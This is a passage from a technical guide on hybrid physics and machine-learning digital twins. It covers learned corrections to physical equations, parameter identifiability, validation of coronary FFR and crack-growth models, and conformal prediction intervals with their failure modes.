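A neural network can take the place of the Gaussian process, in which case the developer needs some way to stop it from taking over the physics. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, proposed a method called APHYNITY. It writes the rate of change of a system as a physical part plus a learned part, and training looks for the smallest learned part that still reproduces the observed behaviour. In practice the software does this gradually:

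1. It predicts a whole trajectory from its starting point, using both parts.
2. It adds the size of the learned part to the error in the trajectory, multiplied by a weight.
3. It adjusts the physical parameters and the network together to reduce the total.
4. It raises the weight on the trajectory error and repeats.

Yin and colleagues tested this approach on three simulated systems after leaving a known effect out of the equations. Forecast errors are logarithms of the mean squared error, so lower values are better.

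| | Reacting chemicals that spread | Damped wave | Swinging pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect left out | The reactions | Damping | Friction |
| Parameter error, physics alone | 67.6% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Parameter error, APHYNITY | 2.3% | 0.31% | 4.0% |
| Forecast error, physics alone | −1.26 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| Forecast error, best purely learned model | −4.60 | −2.51 | −2.84 |
| Forecast error, APHYNITY | −5.10 | −4.64 | −7.86 |

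Both the parameters and the forecasts improved, so the conflict between them seems to have gone away here. For the chemicals, most of the improvement in the parameters came from including a network, because the same hybrid without the size penalty had a parameter error of 6.4 per cent. The penalty produced the rest of the improvement, and also shrank the network to almost nothing when Yin and colleagues put the reactions back into the equations.

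The method would still fail on the simple machine. Yin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the smallest correction is unique and the physical part it accompanies is the member of its family closest to the truth. For the machine, that family is all straight lines through zero. If the modeller measures closeness by squared error at the four efforts, the closest line is the least-squares line, which again gives a θ of 0.558.

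The pendulum probably did better because changing the gravity term can do little to reproduce the missing friction. Friction depends on speed and gravity's pull depends on the angle, and the two are nearly uncorrelated over a full swing. In the simple machine, by contrast, the lost work rises with effort just as the ideal work does, so a lower efficiency can reproduce most of the loss. A developer can check for this overlap by computing how strongly the suspected missing effect correlates with the known terms in the available data.

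*Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026) divides the size of the neural correction by the size of the physical term, and treats a ratio far below 1 as the desired result. A high ratio is a good sign that the physics is inadequate, but a low one is only weak evidence that the parameters are correct. For the simple machine, the ratio is about 4 per cent with the wrong efficiency and 15 per cent with the right one.

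### A correction inside a PINN

*Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zou, Meng and Karniadakis corrected a PINN in 2024. A second network outputs a correction, which the software adds to the physical equation before computing the equation error. Training adjusts both networks, so the solution can fit the data and still satisfy the corrected equation.

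Zhou and colleagues built their own version and tested it on a quantity u that changes at the rate λu(1 − u) plus an outside input, with a true λ of 1.5. They then replaced the correct term with λcos(u). The fitted λ was 0.237, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. The error in the whole term was 42 per cent, but the error in u was just 3 per cent, so a developer who checked only u might have accepted the model. Adding a correction network reduced the error in the term to 2.7 per cent and the error in u to 0.3 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent achieved with the correct equation. However, Zhou and colleagues fixed λ at 0.2 before training the correction, so the model predicted u well but gave no estimate of λ.

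Another of their tests shows how little the correction may mean by itself. A fluid that gets thinner as it shears faster, as blood does, flows between two flat walls, and the model wrongly gives it a constant viscosity μ. For this case they could work out the exact correction by hand. With their constants it is

s = −1 + 64μ|y|³

where y is the distance from the centre and the walls are at 0.5. They set μ to 0.1, so the correction at the wall is −0.2. Had they chosen 0.2, it would have been +0.6, with exactly the same velocity everywhere. An engineer who tried to read a physical cause from the correction's sign would be reading the developer's choice of μ.

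Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with the corrected PINNs of Zou, Meng and Karniadakis, using a fluid that becomes more viscous the faster it is sheared, in a box with a moving lid. Fitting a constant viscosity gave an error of 9.8 per cent in the horizontal velocity. The corrected PINNs reduced this to 1.3 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues' method reduced it to 1.0 per cent. However, the training data included pressure at 6,561 points, and pressure is what a cardiologist wants the model to find in a coronary artery.

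In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to neural operators, which handle many cases after one round of training. On Burgers' equation, they compared using the correct equation, no equation, and three wrong ones: one with an extra term, one without the term that steepens the wave, and one without the term that spreads it out.

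| Training | Error in the solution |
|---|---|
| Data and the correct equation | 0.8% |
| Data only | 2.1% |
| Data and a wrong equation | 6.6% to 14.2% |
| Data, a wrong equation and a learned correction | 0.95% to 1.01% |

Ma and colleagues found that forcing the network to obey a wrong equation gave worse results than using no physics, while adding a learned correction to that equation gave better results than either. The correction was wrong by 19 to 25 per cent, even though the solution was accurate to about 1 per cent. They trained on 2,000 starting waves and tested on 100 more of the same kind, so the accurate solutions show that the correction works for familiar cases. An error that large in the correction could well matter more for unfamiliar ones.

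### Restricting what the correction can do

Developers can also give the correction less opportunity to imitate the physics by placing its network before the physical model. According to *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025), a network that processes the physical model's output can override the physics, but one that supplies the model's input cannot, because every prediction still has to pass through the equations.

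Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, give an example with three inputs, where engineers already know how the output depends on the third:

y = x₃ / (x₃ + p) × f(x₁, x₂)

Here p is a physical parameter and f is a network. Because x₃ is not an input to the network, the developer needs four experiments instead of eight in the simplest case. The model can also extrapolate to untested values of x₃ as long as the known formula holds. A correction added to the output of a physical model usually extrapolates worse.

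Limiting the inputs works for cracks too. The developer could give the network the size of the last overload and the number of cycles since, instead of ΔK, which lets it reproduce the Paris law, and force its output to zero when there has been no overload. Data from cracks under steady loads would then determine C and m, and the network would model only the effect of overloads. In the coronary model, the developer could let a correction change the resistance of the narrowing in proportion to the calcium on the scan. Data from patients without calcium would then determine the small-vessel resistance, and the network could no longer absorb the scanner's error into that resistance, as it did when it learned 6 instead of 4.

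Both designs depend on knowing roughly where the missing effect acts. If the real cause is a bad batch of metal, a correction for overloads cannot represent it, and C will absorb the error as before.

More varied data can also separate parameters from corrections. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends fitting several outputs or operating conditions together. Spitieris and Steinsland (2022) developed a calibration method that shares information between the twins of different individuals. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that training across related tasks can make the physical parameters of some hybrid models identifiable.

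Suppose ten of the simple machines have different efficiencies but the same discrepancy δ(x), due to work lost at each effort x. Subtracting one machine's output from another's at the same effort cancels δ and gives the difference between their efficiencies. However, adding 0.1 to every efficiency and subtracting 0.1x from δ would change no prediction, so the data from all ten still cannot determine the efficiencies themselves. Measuring one machine's efficiency in a laboratory would determine the other nine, so a fleet operator could have good reason to pay for a careful test of one part.

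### Keeping several physical models

A developer who suspects that an equation is incomplete can also fit several plausible replacements. For the simple machine, two candidates with growing losses are a line minus a squared term and a curve that levels off exponentially. The table shows the results of fitting each model to the same four measurements.

| Model | Fitted θ | Work at effort 6 | Work at effort 20 |
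|---|---|---|---|
| θx | 0.558 | 3.35 | 11.2 |
| θx − bx² | 0.641 | 2.95 | 2.9 |
| θ(1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)/k | 0.647 | 2.99 | 5.9 |
| Actual machine | 0.65 | 3.00 | 6.5 |

Neither curved model has the right formula, but both come within 0.004 of every measurement and within 2 per cent of the true efficiency. They nearly agree at an effort of 6, but at 20 one predicts twice as much work as the other. The modeller can tell from this disagreement that the measurements do not support a prediction at 20.

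The disagreement between the two models is a warning, but it should not be used as an error range because the true value at 20 lies outside it. Averaging would not help much either. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe hybrids that weight each prediction by its expected accuracy, but these two models fit the measurements about equally well, so they would get similar weights and the average at 20 would be around 4.4. The example is also easier than a real case because its measurements have no noise. O'Hagan points out that with realistic noise, it takes a lot of data to detect that the machine's output curves at all.

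### Strict physics or a free correction

One policy is to keep the equations unchanged and refuse cases outside the range where they hold. For the simple machine, that could mean using only efforts up to 2. With 91 measurements, O'Hagan's estimate is then 0.611, which is closer to the true value than 0.571, although its standard deviation is nearly twice as large. Under this policy, the modeller gives no answer at an effort of 6.

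Strict physics is also easier to audit. McShannon and Dietrich can recover the coefficient that a trained PINN actually uses by finding the value that best satisfies the equation across the network's output, which they then compare with the documented value. On Burgers' equation, their check caught every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2 per cent or more and raised false alarms on 3 of 300 correct ones. On another problem, where the wrong value was also built into the network's structure, it missed errors of up to 2 per cent. The check can catch a wrong unit or an outdated file, but it cannot show that the documented value is right for a particular patient.

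Refusing a case also requires detecting that the equations do not fit it. *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* proposes a diagnostic for whether a given equation and dataset have any common solution. Even with a perfect diagnostic, refusals would be most frequent among unusual patients and aircraft. Refusing to model heavily calcified coronary arteries and diseased small vessels may be honest, but many of the hardest cases would then still need measurement with a pressure wire.

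The alternative is to let a learned component correct the equations and to make no claims about the parameters. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* credits the statistician Plumlee with the argument that calibration should aim for good predictions, whether or not the data determine the parameters. This policy is reasonable if developers follow it consistently and do not show C to an engineer as if it were a property of the alloy. Developers are often tempted to claim both better predictions and physically meaningful parameters. In *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, Zhou and Köhler (2026) recovered the tyre parameters of a simulated racing car. For data from a real car, they added a neural correction that improved the predictions, and they describe the model as still physically interpretable. Its equations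 are still readable, but better predictions do not show that the tyre parameters are right.

The better policy often depends on the intended use. Planning an operation usually means predicting how the body will behave after the operation changes it. A correction learned from a narrowed artery may include effects of the narrowing, so it may not hold after a stent widens the artery. Strict physics, with refusals, is therefore safer for a surgeon comparing operations. An aircraft that keeps flying the same routes stays closer to its past data, apart from the growing crack, so a free correction is easier to justify for forecasts that extend only to the next inspection.

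### When the correction has a physical meaning

The conflict largely disappears if the learned part represents something a laboratory can measure separately. In a review of PINNs, Raissi, Perdikaris and colleagues (2024) call partly known physics the most interesting case for most real applications, giving the example of a modeller who knows the conservation law but not how the material behaves. Blood flow fits this description well, because the balance of forces is certain but we don't know exactly how viscosity changes with shear.

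A developer can therefore replace the constant viscosity with a learned curve of viscosity against shear rate. This curve describes the fluid, so a laboratory can test it on a blood sample and the developer can use it in a different artery. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar approach for flow between two walls. They compared their additive correction with a network that learned viscosity at each position. Both predicted the velocity accurately, but the additive correction gave a better estimate of the outside force on the fluid. A physically meaningful correction may therefore be somewhat less accurate, although this is evidence from only one test. Viscosity by position is also less useful than viscosity by shear rate, because it applies only to the channel in which the network learned it.

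Cracks grow faster than the Paris law predicts as they approach the size at which the part breaks. Forman's equation accounts for this with one more constant, the material's fracture toughness, which a laboratory can measure by breaking a separate specimen. An engineer can also estimate the toughness by fitting the equation to crack growth data. If the two values match, that is evidence that the correction represents the right effect, while a mismatch means the model is still missing something else.

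A physical name is not enough. Toughness fitted only to the aircraft's own cracks could absorb a faulty load sensor just as C can.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Decide what people will use.** If surgeons or engineers will see only the prediction, treat the parameters as tuning parameters and hide them. If someone will act on a parameter, plan an independent measurement of it.
2. **Compare the intended cases with the data.** List the loads, crack lengths, anatomies and treatments that the model will meet, and mark those that the data do not cover. A free correction has no support there.
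3. **Look for a known law.** If one exists for the missing effect and a laboratory can measure its constants, add it before adding a network.
4. **Write down what is known about the remaining gap.** State where it must be zero, which direction it must take and which inputs it can depend on. Build these into the correction.
5. **Fit several versions.** Include the strict equations, at least one rival law, and the correction with and without a size penalty. Repeat each fit on separate ranges of the data. Simulated cases with a known effect removed can show whether the chosen method would have found it.
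6. **Compare the results for the intended cases.** If the versions agree on the prediction and on the parameter, the developer can report both, with the evidence from step 1. If they agree only on the prediction, report that alone. If the predictions differ enough to change the decision, refuse the case or take another measurement.

For the simple machine, the two curved models and the known behaviour of friction would support an efficiency of about 0.65 and a prediction of about 3.0 at an effort of 6. The modeller should not give a prediction for an effort of 20 until someone has tested the machine at higher efforts.

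## Testing the surrogate, the physics and the uncertainty

Validation measures only a twin's total error, so the developer has to test in stages, from the code to the complete system in ordinary use, to find where the error comes from.

### The order of tests

| Test | Coronary model | Crack model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Compute flow in a straight tube | Compute crack growth under constant loads, where the Paris law has an exact solution |
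| Numerical error | Repeat the calculation on finer grids | Repeat it with fewer load cycles per step |
| Surrogate against solver | Give both the same arteries | Give both the same wing loads and compare the stresses |
| Solver against reality | Compare with pressures in a laboratory replica of known shape | Compare with cracks in specimens under known loads |
| Whole system against reality | Compare with pressure-wire readings, using routine scans | Compare with cracks that inspectors later measure in service |

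Suppose the flow solver gives an FFR of 0.790 on a coarse grid, 0.778 when the developer halves the grid spacing, and 0.775 when they halve it again. The change shrinks by a factor of four, from 0.012 to 0.003. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, further refinement would lower the result by a total of about 0.001. This is the estimated numerical error on the finest grid, and it is negligible beside the other errors.

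*Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) of Digital Twins* (Waters, 2025) recommends testing single units, then units working together, then the whole system. Testing units together matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, errors can spread from one component of a twin to another, although developers usually build and evaluate the components separately. A developer who skips the early tests can miss errors that cancel, such as a coarse grid that makes every FFR 0.03 too high and a small-vessel rule that makes it 0.03 too low.

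Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has done the early tests. *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins* (Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues) notes that publications on medical models seldom discuss formal verification. In *Comparative diagnostic performance and stability of deep learning- and CFD-based CT-FFR*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a commercial flow solver whose vendor does not disclose its grid density or stopping criteria. They could compare its results with pressure-wire readings but could not work out how much of the error was numerical.

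### A near-perfect surrogate with ordinary accuracy

Itu and colleagues published a coronary surrogate in 2016 that shows how much the results of these tests can differ. They trained a neural network on about 12,000 synthetic arteries, using FFR values from a simplified flow model. They then ran the network and the flow model on scans of 87 patients with 125 narrowings, and compared both with pressure-wire readings.

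| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Network with flow model | Correlation 0.9994; average difference −0.0008, standard deviation 0.0039 |
| Network with pressure wire | Correlation 0.729 |
| Same side of 0.80 as the pressure wire | 104 of 125 narrowings (83.2%) |
| Computing time | 2.4 seconds instead of 196 |

The correlation of 0.9994 shows that the network ranks and spaces the arteries almost exactly as the flow model does. The correlation would be just as high if every prediction were 0.05 too low, so the average difference is also needed. Together, the two figures show that the network's predictions are nearly always within 0.01 of the flow model's, at least for arteries like these.

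The correlation of 0.729 means that the network's estimates account for only about half of the variation in the measured values. The network missed 7 of the 38 narrowings that restricted flow and raised a false alarm for 14 of the 87 that did not. Its 83 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because calling every narrowing harmless would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The sample is also small, so detecting 31 of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 67 to 91 per cent.

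A more accurate surrogate would hardly improve agreement with the pressure wire. In *A stepwise strategy integrating dynamic stress CT myocardial perfusion*, which used different software, about 95 per cent of the differences between CT-based FFR and the pressure wire lay between −0.20 and 0.26, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. The variances of independent errors add, so a surrogate error of 0.004 raises the total from 0.1200 to 0.1201. The remaining error comes from the scan, the reconstructed shape, the physiological rules and the flow equations, with a little from the pressure wire. The network learned the physiological rules and flow equations from its training data and takes the reconstructed shape as input, so it inherits the errors in all three.

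The MACHINE study confirmed this in more patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Machine-Learning Approach* (Coenen, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared a network with a flow solver in 351 patients with 525 vessels, at five centres on three continents. Their results had a correlation of 0.997. Both had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84, so a randomly chosen vessel with restricted flow had an 84 per cent chance of getting a lower estimate than one without. Doctors reading the scans by eye achieved 0.69. The network was clearly useful, as it raised accuracy per vessel from 58 to 78 per cent, but the equal AUCs show only that replacing the solver did not reduce accuracy.

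Replacing the solver with the network also saved less time than the computing figures suggest. Tesche, De Cecco and colleagues compared the same two approaches and found that the whole analysis took 40.5 minutes with the network and 43.4 minutes with the solver. Most of that time went to other steps, presumably preparing the arteries' shapes.

Agreement between a network and a flow solver is weak evidence that either is right, because even a network that is not a copy of the solver can have similar errors. Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared a commercial deep-learning product with another company's flow solver in 277 vessels and found AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89. Both did worse at the second hospital, where the network's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.93 at the first, and the solver's was 0.85, compared with 0.93. The researchers report that the differences between hospitals were not statistically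 significant, but the intervals they give for the two hospitals barely touch. A likely reason for the shared drop is that both products depend on the same scans, although the second hospital may also have had harder cases.

### Errors near the threshold

An average over all patients includes many easy cases. *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* describes a 2017 meta-analysis of 908 narrowings in which CT-based FFR agreed with the pressure wire 81.9 per cent of the time. Agreement was 97.9 per cent for estimates above 0.90, but only 46.1 per cent for estimates between 0.70 and 0.80. Every estimate in that range counts as restricting flow, but more than half of those narrowings did not restrict flow when measured with the pressure wire.

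Other studies report much better figures for borderline cases. *CT-FFR by expanding coronary tree with Newton–Krylov–Schwarz method* found an accuracy of 79.7 per cent in 133 vessels with a measured FFR between 0.75 and 0.85. The CT-FFR-CHINA trial, reported in *Diagnostic Performance of CT FFR*, found an accuracy of 80.0 per cent in its grey zone, compared with 88.8 per cent overall. In the grey zone, more calcium made CT-FFR more likely to miss a restriction.

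Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the borderline cases. The meta-analysis grouped patients by the software's estimate, while the 133 vessels were grouped by the pressure-wire reading. A cardiologist deciding whether to use the wire has only the estimate, so the useful figure is the accuracy at each estimated value.

The choice of cases can also hide a bias. Zhou, Guo and colleagues defined their grey zone as a measured FFR of 0.75 to 0.80, so all 162 vessels in it did restrict flow. The network classified 86.4 per cent of them correctly and the solver 84.6 per cent. But both underestimated FFR in these vessels by more than 0.08 on average, which made them more likely to give the right answer. Among vessels that did not restrict flow, the network gave false alarms in 41 per cent and the solver in 37 per cent. A fair test near the threshold needs cases from both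 sides of it.

### Testing the uncertainty

A twin should report an interval with each estimate, and the developer can test both. Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval. If a twin gives 90 per cent intervals for 200 new patients, about 180 of the measured values should fall inside their intervals. The developer must also report the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0 to 1 would cover every FFR but be useless.

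There are three common ways to produce intervals for a neural network. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights, updates it with the data, and makes predictions with many sets of weights drawn from the updated distribution. An ensemble method trains several networks from different random starting points and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Conformal prediction takes a trained model and sets the width of its intervals from its errors on cases not used to train it.

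Dropout approximates the Bayesian method with less computation. The software switches off random parts of one network and records how much the output changes.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | High | Relies on the assumed probabilities and equations | Intervals too wide in two PINN case studies |
| Dropout | Low | Usually gives intervals that are too narrow | 77% coverage with a 90% target |
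| Ensemble | One training run per network | The networks can share an error and agree | 52% coverage in one test, good coverage in another |
| Conformal | Low, but needs measured cases kept back from training | Covers only on average, and only for similar cases | 89% coverage with a 90% target |

The three coverage percentages come from *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026), which tested a Fourier neural operator on simulated heat conduction. *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) also found ensembles overconfident, and Bayesian PINNs too conservative. However, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) cites a comparison on turbulent flow in which an ensemble of ten networks had good coverage with half the computation of a Bayesian method. Because these results conflict, developers have to measure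 coverage for their own model rather than rely on a method's reputation.

None of these methods automatically accounts for errors in the physics. Ten surrogates trained on the same flow solver may agree to within 0.004 and all be wrong about a calcified artery. A Bayesian method can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer if its equation is wrong, as the machine with friction showed. The methods can be combined, though. According to *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), Bayesian and dropout uncertainties generally lack a coverage guarantee, but conformal prediction can rescale them into intervals that have one.

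In a hybrid model, the learned part adds uncertainty of its own. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) shows that an interval can be too narrow if it is calculated as though that part were exact. One of its remedies is to retrain the learned part on many random resamples of its data and run the full simulation with each version. The spread of the results shows how much the learned part contributes to the uncertainty, and so whether more training data for it would help. The spread does not reveal an error that all the data share, such as the effect of calcium on one hospital's scans.

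### What conformal prediction guarantees

Suppose a developer has 100 patients with both a CT-based estimate and a pressure-wire reading, and has used none of them for training. These form the calibration set. To get 90 per cent intervals, the developer:

1. calculates how far each estimate is from the pressure-wire reading, ignoring the sign;
2. sorts the 100 errors and takes the 91st smallest, because 90 per cent of 101 is 90.9, rounded up to 91;
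3. adds and subtracts that error from every new estimate.

If the 91st error is 0.19, an estimate of 0.78 becomes an interval from 0.59 to 0.97. This interval reflects the uncertainty in the estimate but doesn't settle the treatment decision.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If the new patient is like the other 100, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the 91 smallest is therefore 91/101, or 90.1 per cent. In general, for a target of 1 − α and n calibration cases,

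1 − α ≤ P(true value is in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are exactly equal. The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 101 cases is equally likely, so nothing about the new patient makes that patient's error likely to be larger or smaller than the others. It doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a bad model gets wide intervals.

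The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A developer has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that the coverage from a single set follows a Beta distribution, which gives these ranges for a 90 per cent target:

| Calibration cases | Coverage for 95% of calibration sets |
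|---|---|
| 20 | 75% to 99% |
| 100 | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

They instead propose a guarantee for the individual calibration set, which makes the intervals wider. With 100 patients, for example, using the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st gives a 98 per cent chance that the true coverage is at least 90 per cent.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have heavily calcified arteries. If the intervals cover 94 per cent of the other patients and only 54 per cent of the calcified ones, overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent. Coverage can also be uneven within one prediction. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) used conformal prediction with a 95 per cent target on the stress in a deforming piece of material. Coverage was close to the target overall, but in one case the intervals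 covered only 53 per cent of the points. The model was overconfident where the stress concentrated, which is the kind of place where a crack would start or grow.

The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues call group-balanced conformal prediction. Each group then needs at least nine measured cases of its own for a 90 per cent interval of finite width, and with only nine, the largest error in the group sets that width. Checking the coverage takes even more cases. If the intervals cover 27 of 30 calcified patients, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent.

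Developers must also calibrate uncertainty intervals against real measurements rather than the physics model's output. If Itu and colleagues' network were calibrated against the flow model's FFR, its 90 per cent intervals would extend only about 0.006 either side of each prediction. They would cover the flow model's FFR 90 per cent of the time, but with a typical error of 0.12 against the pressure wire, they would cover the patient's measured FFR only about 4 per cent of the time.

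### How a changed population breaks the guarantee

Suppose a hospital uses the developer's software and intervals unchanged, but half its patients have heavily calcified arteries, compared with a tenth in the calibration set. Coverage stays at 54 per cent for these patients and 94 per cent for the rest, but overall coverage drops from 90 to 74 per cent. The guarantee no longer applies because the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration set. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such violations of exchangeability as all too common.

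For coronary software, the patients in the calibration set are likely to differ from the intended patients, because the set can include only those whose doctors ordered a pressure-wire measurement. In Zhou, Guo and colleagues' study, 186 of the 220 patients had an FFR of 0.80 or below, a much higher share than one would expect among all patients who have a heart scan for chest pain.

If only the mix of patients has changed, the developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists this among several remedies. In the example, giving the calcified patients more weight would widen the intervals and restore 90 per cent coverage on average, provided the calibration set contains enough of them. Weighting cannot help if the relation between scan and FFR has changed. For instance, intervals calibrated on narrowed arteries are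 unreliable for the same arteries after stenting.

A third approach adjusts the intervals as new measurements arrive, widening them after misses and narrowing them after successes. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), this method works even under large and unknown changes, but guarantees coverage only on average over the whole stream of cases. Wide intervals later could offset a run of misses on one type of aircraft. The method also needs the true value after each prediction. Inspectors will usually measure a crack eventually, but a patient sent home with an estimated FFR of 0.90 may never have a pressure-wire measurement.

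### Test data that are not independent

All these results are too optimistic if the model was trained on data very similar to the test cases, a problem called data leakage. The most common form is splitting one patient's data between the training and test sets. Two narrowings in the same patient share a scan, a heart and a set of small vessels. If the developer randomly assigns 80 per cent of narrowings to the training set, then when one of a patient's two narrowings is in the test set, the other has about an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set. A network that has learned that patient's small-vessel resistance will then perform better on the test narrowing than it would on one from a new patient.

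Repeated measurements of the same crack leak even more easily between training and test sets. Suppose inspectors measure a crack at 5.0, 5.6 and then 6.3 mm, and a random split puts only the middle value in the test set. A model can average the other two to get 5.65 mm, which is almost right, without learning anything about crack growth. In service, the twin has to forecast the next measurement without knowing the one after it.

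Synthetic data should also be split by patient. If a developer makes 252 artery shapes by altering the scans of seven patients, all 36 shapes from each patient should go in either the training set or the test set. Rotated copies of an artery should stay in the same set as the original. A developer who uses the test set to choose a network, a loss weight or a refusal rule has made it part of the training and needs new cases for the final test.

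EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) lists inappropriate data splits as a common mistake in developing machine learning for aviation. The report covers a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA, and its conclusions are not necessarily the agency's. They worked on three applications, including a system for detecting dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft.

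The project also examined whether mathematics could replace some of the testing. A generalisation bound is a calculated limit on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. The project obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. The calculations also assume good data, and the project found no tool that could directly measure whether a data set is complete and representative. Developers of deep networks therefore still depend on well-chosen test cases.

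### Trying to make the twin fail

A robustness test takes the conditions in which the twin will be used and makes them harder. The developer should write down the acceptable result beforehand: the prediction stays accurate, the uncertainty interval widens enough to include the true value, or the twin withholds its prediction.

Testing on randomly withheld flights shows how well the twin predicts another flight by an aircraft already in its training data. To test the twin on a new aircraft, the developer must withhold all the data from some aircraft, and to test it on a new type of mission, every flight of one type, such as low-altitude patrols. The developer of a coronary twin can train it on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. They should report each hospital's results separately, because the worst hospital matters more than the average.

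The damage-detection system in the EASA project had a target of 95 per cent accuracy, and the project warns developers to check how the 5 per cent of errors that this allows are distributed. Missing one dent in twenty at random is a different problem from missing nearly all the lightning damage on one part of the wing.

**Corrupting or removing inputs** tests whether the twin responds to them correctly. For smooth flow, the resistance of a narrowing is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its diameter. If the scan shows 1.4 mm instead of the true 1.5 mm, the computed resistance is 32 per cent too high. In the simplified coronary model with Rₛ = 1 and Rₘ = 4, FFR then drops from 0.80 to 0.75. An error of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to change the decision for a patient whose true FFR is slightly above the threshold, and the twin's interval should reflect that. If the twin's output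 hardly changes, the network may not be using the narrowing. Stable output alone does not show that a network is accurate, because one that gave 0.85 for every artery would also be stable.

For an aircraft, the developer can disconnect a strain gauge, make its reading drift, or freeze the reading at its last value. Frozen readings are often the hardest to notice because they look plausible. The shallow decision tree in Kapteyn and Willcox's drone twin used only two gauges, and it would still assign a damage level if one of them failed.

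Simulated tests should include physics that the twin leaves out. If a developer tests a Paris-law twin on cracks simulated with the Paris law, the twin will recover the right constants and predict accurately. Simulating the cracks with Forman's equation gives a harder test, because it includes the faster growth shortly before the part breaks, which the Paris law omits.

In one example, a part breaks at a crack length of 100 mm, m = 3 and the load returns to zero in every cycle. In the simulation, the crack takes 100,000 cycles to grow from 4 to 9 mm. The twin fits C to that growth and forecasts another 125,000 cycles until the crack reaches 64 mm. The simulated crack takes only about 87,000, so the forecast is 43 per cent too long, although the twin reproduced the time for the early growth exactly. An inspection at half the forecast life would be in time, but one at three-quarters would be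 too late. The test shows how large a forecast error this omission could cause, and the developer can repeat the test for overloads, corrosion or any other effect that someone can simulate.

**Searching for the worst case.** If the surrogate is badly wrong for one in 10,000 of the arteries it might be given, a thousand random tests have a 90 per cent chance of including none of those arteries. In *Challenges and opportunities in uncertainty quantification for healthcare and biological systems*, Kimpton, Paun and colleagues (2025) recommend checking a surrogate across its whole range of inputs and choosing further simulations where they will add the most information. A developer can also use an optimiser to change the artery's shape, within realistic limits, to make the gap between surrogate and solver as large as possible. The developer can add the resulting arteries to the next training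 set, but then needs a new search to test the retrained network.

Formal methods go further and prove that no bad case exists within stated limits. For example, a program might prove that the network's predicted FFR stays below 0.80 for every diameter within 0.05 mm of the one on the scan. The EASA project found that most such proofs are currently local, covering only a small region around one input. Formal methods also become difficult to apply to large networks. Statistical tests can sample a much wider range but prove nothing about the cases between samples, so the project recommends combining the two approaches. A proof about the network's predictions also doesn't show that they match the artery's true FFR.

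### Checking that the twin refuses when it should

A twin can justifiably abstain from answering when the case is unlike those it was built for or when the answer is too uncertain for the decision, and these two conditions need separate tests.

To test whether the twin recognises unfamiliar cases, the developer gives it inputs that it ought to reject. The synthetic arteries used to train Itu and colleagues' type of network did not include aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall) or rare malformations. Such a network will still produce an FFR for an artery with an aneurysm, so the software needs a separate check to detect aneurysms. Zhou, Guo and colleagues excluded patients with severe calcification, complete blockages, earlier bypass surgery or poor scans. Their results cannot support using either product on such patients, and cautiously designed software would reject their scans.

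The developer has to choose a range of estimates that are too uncertain to lead to an answer. *A stepwise strategy integrating dynamic stress CT myocardial perfusion* set aside estimates from 0.76 to 0.86 so that at least 95 per cent of the remaining positive and negative results would be correct. In the 2017 meta-analysis, 95 per cent certainty required an estimate below 0.53 or above 0.93, which makes the uncertain range four times as wide. The studies used different patients, software and calculations, so a developer cannot copy a range from the literature. They have to set it on one group of patients and confirm it on another.

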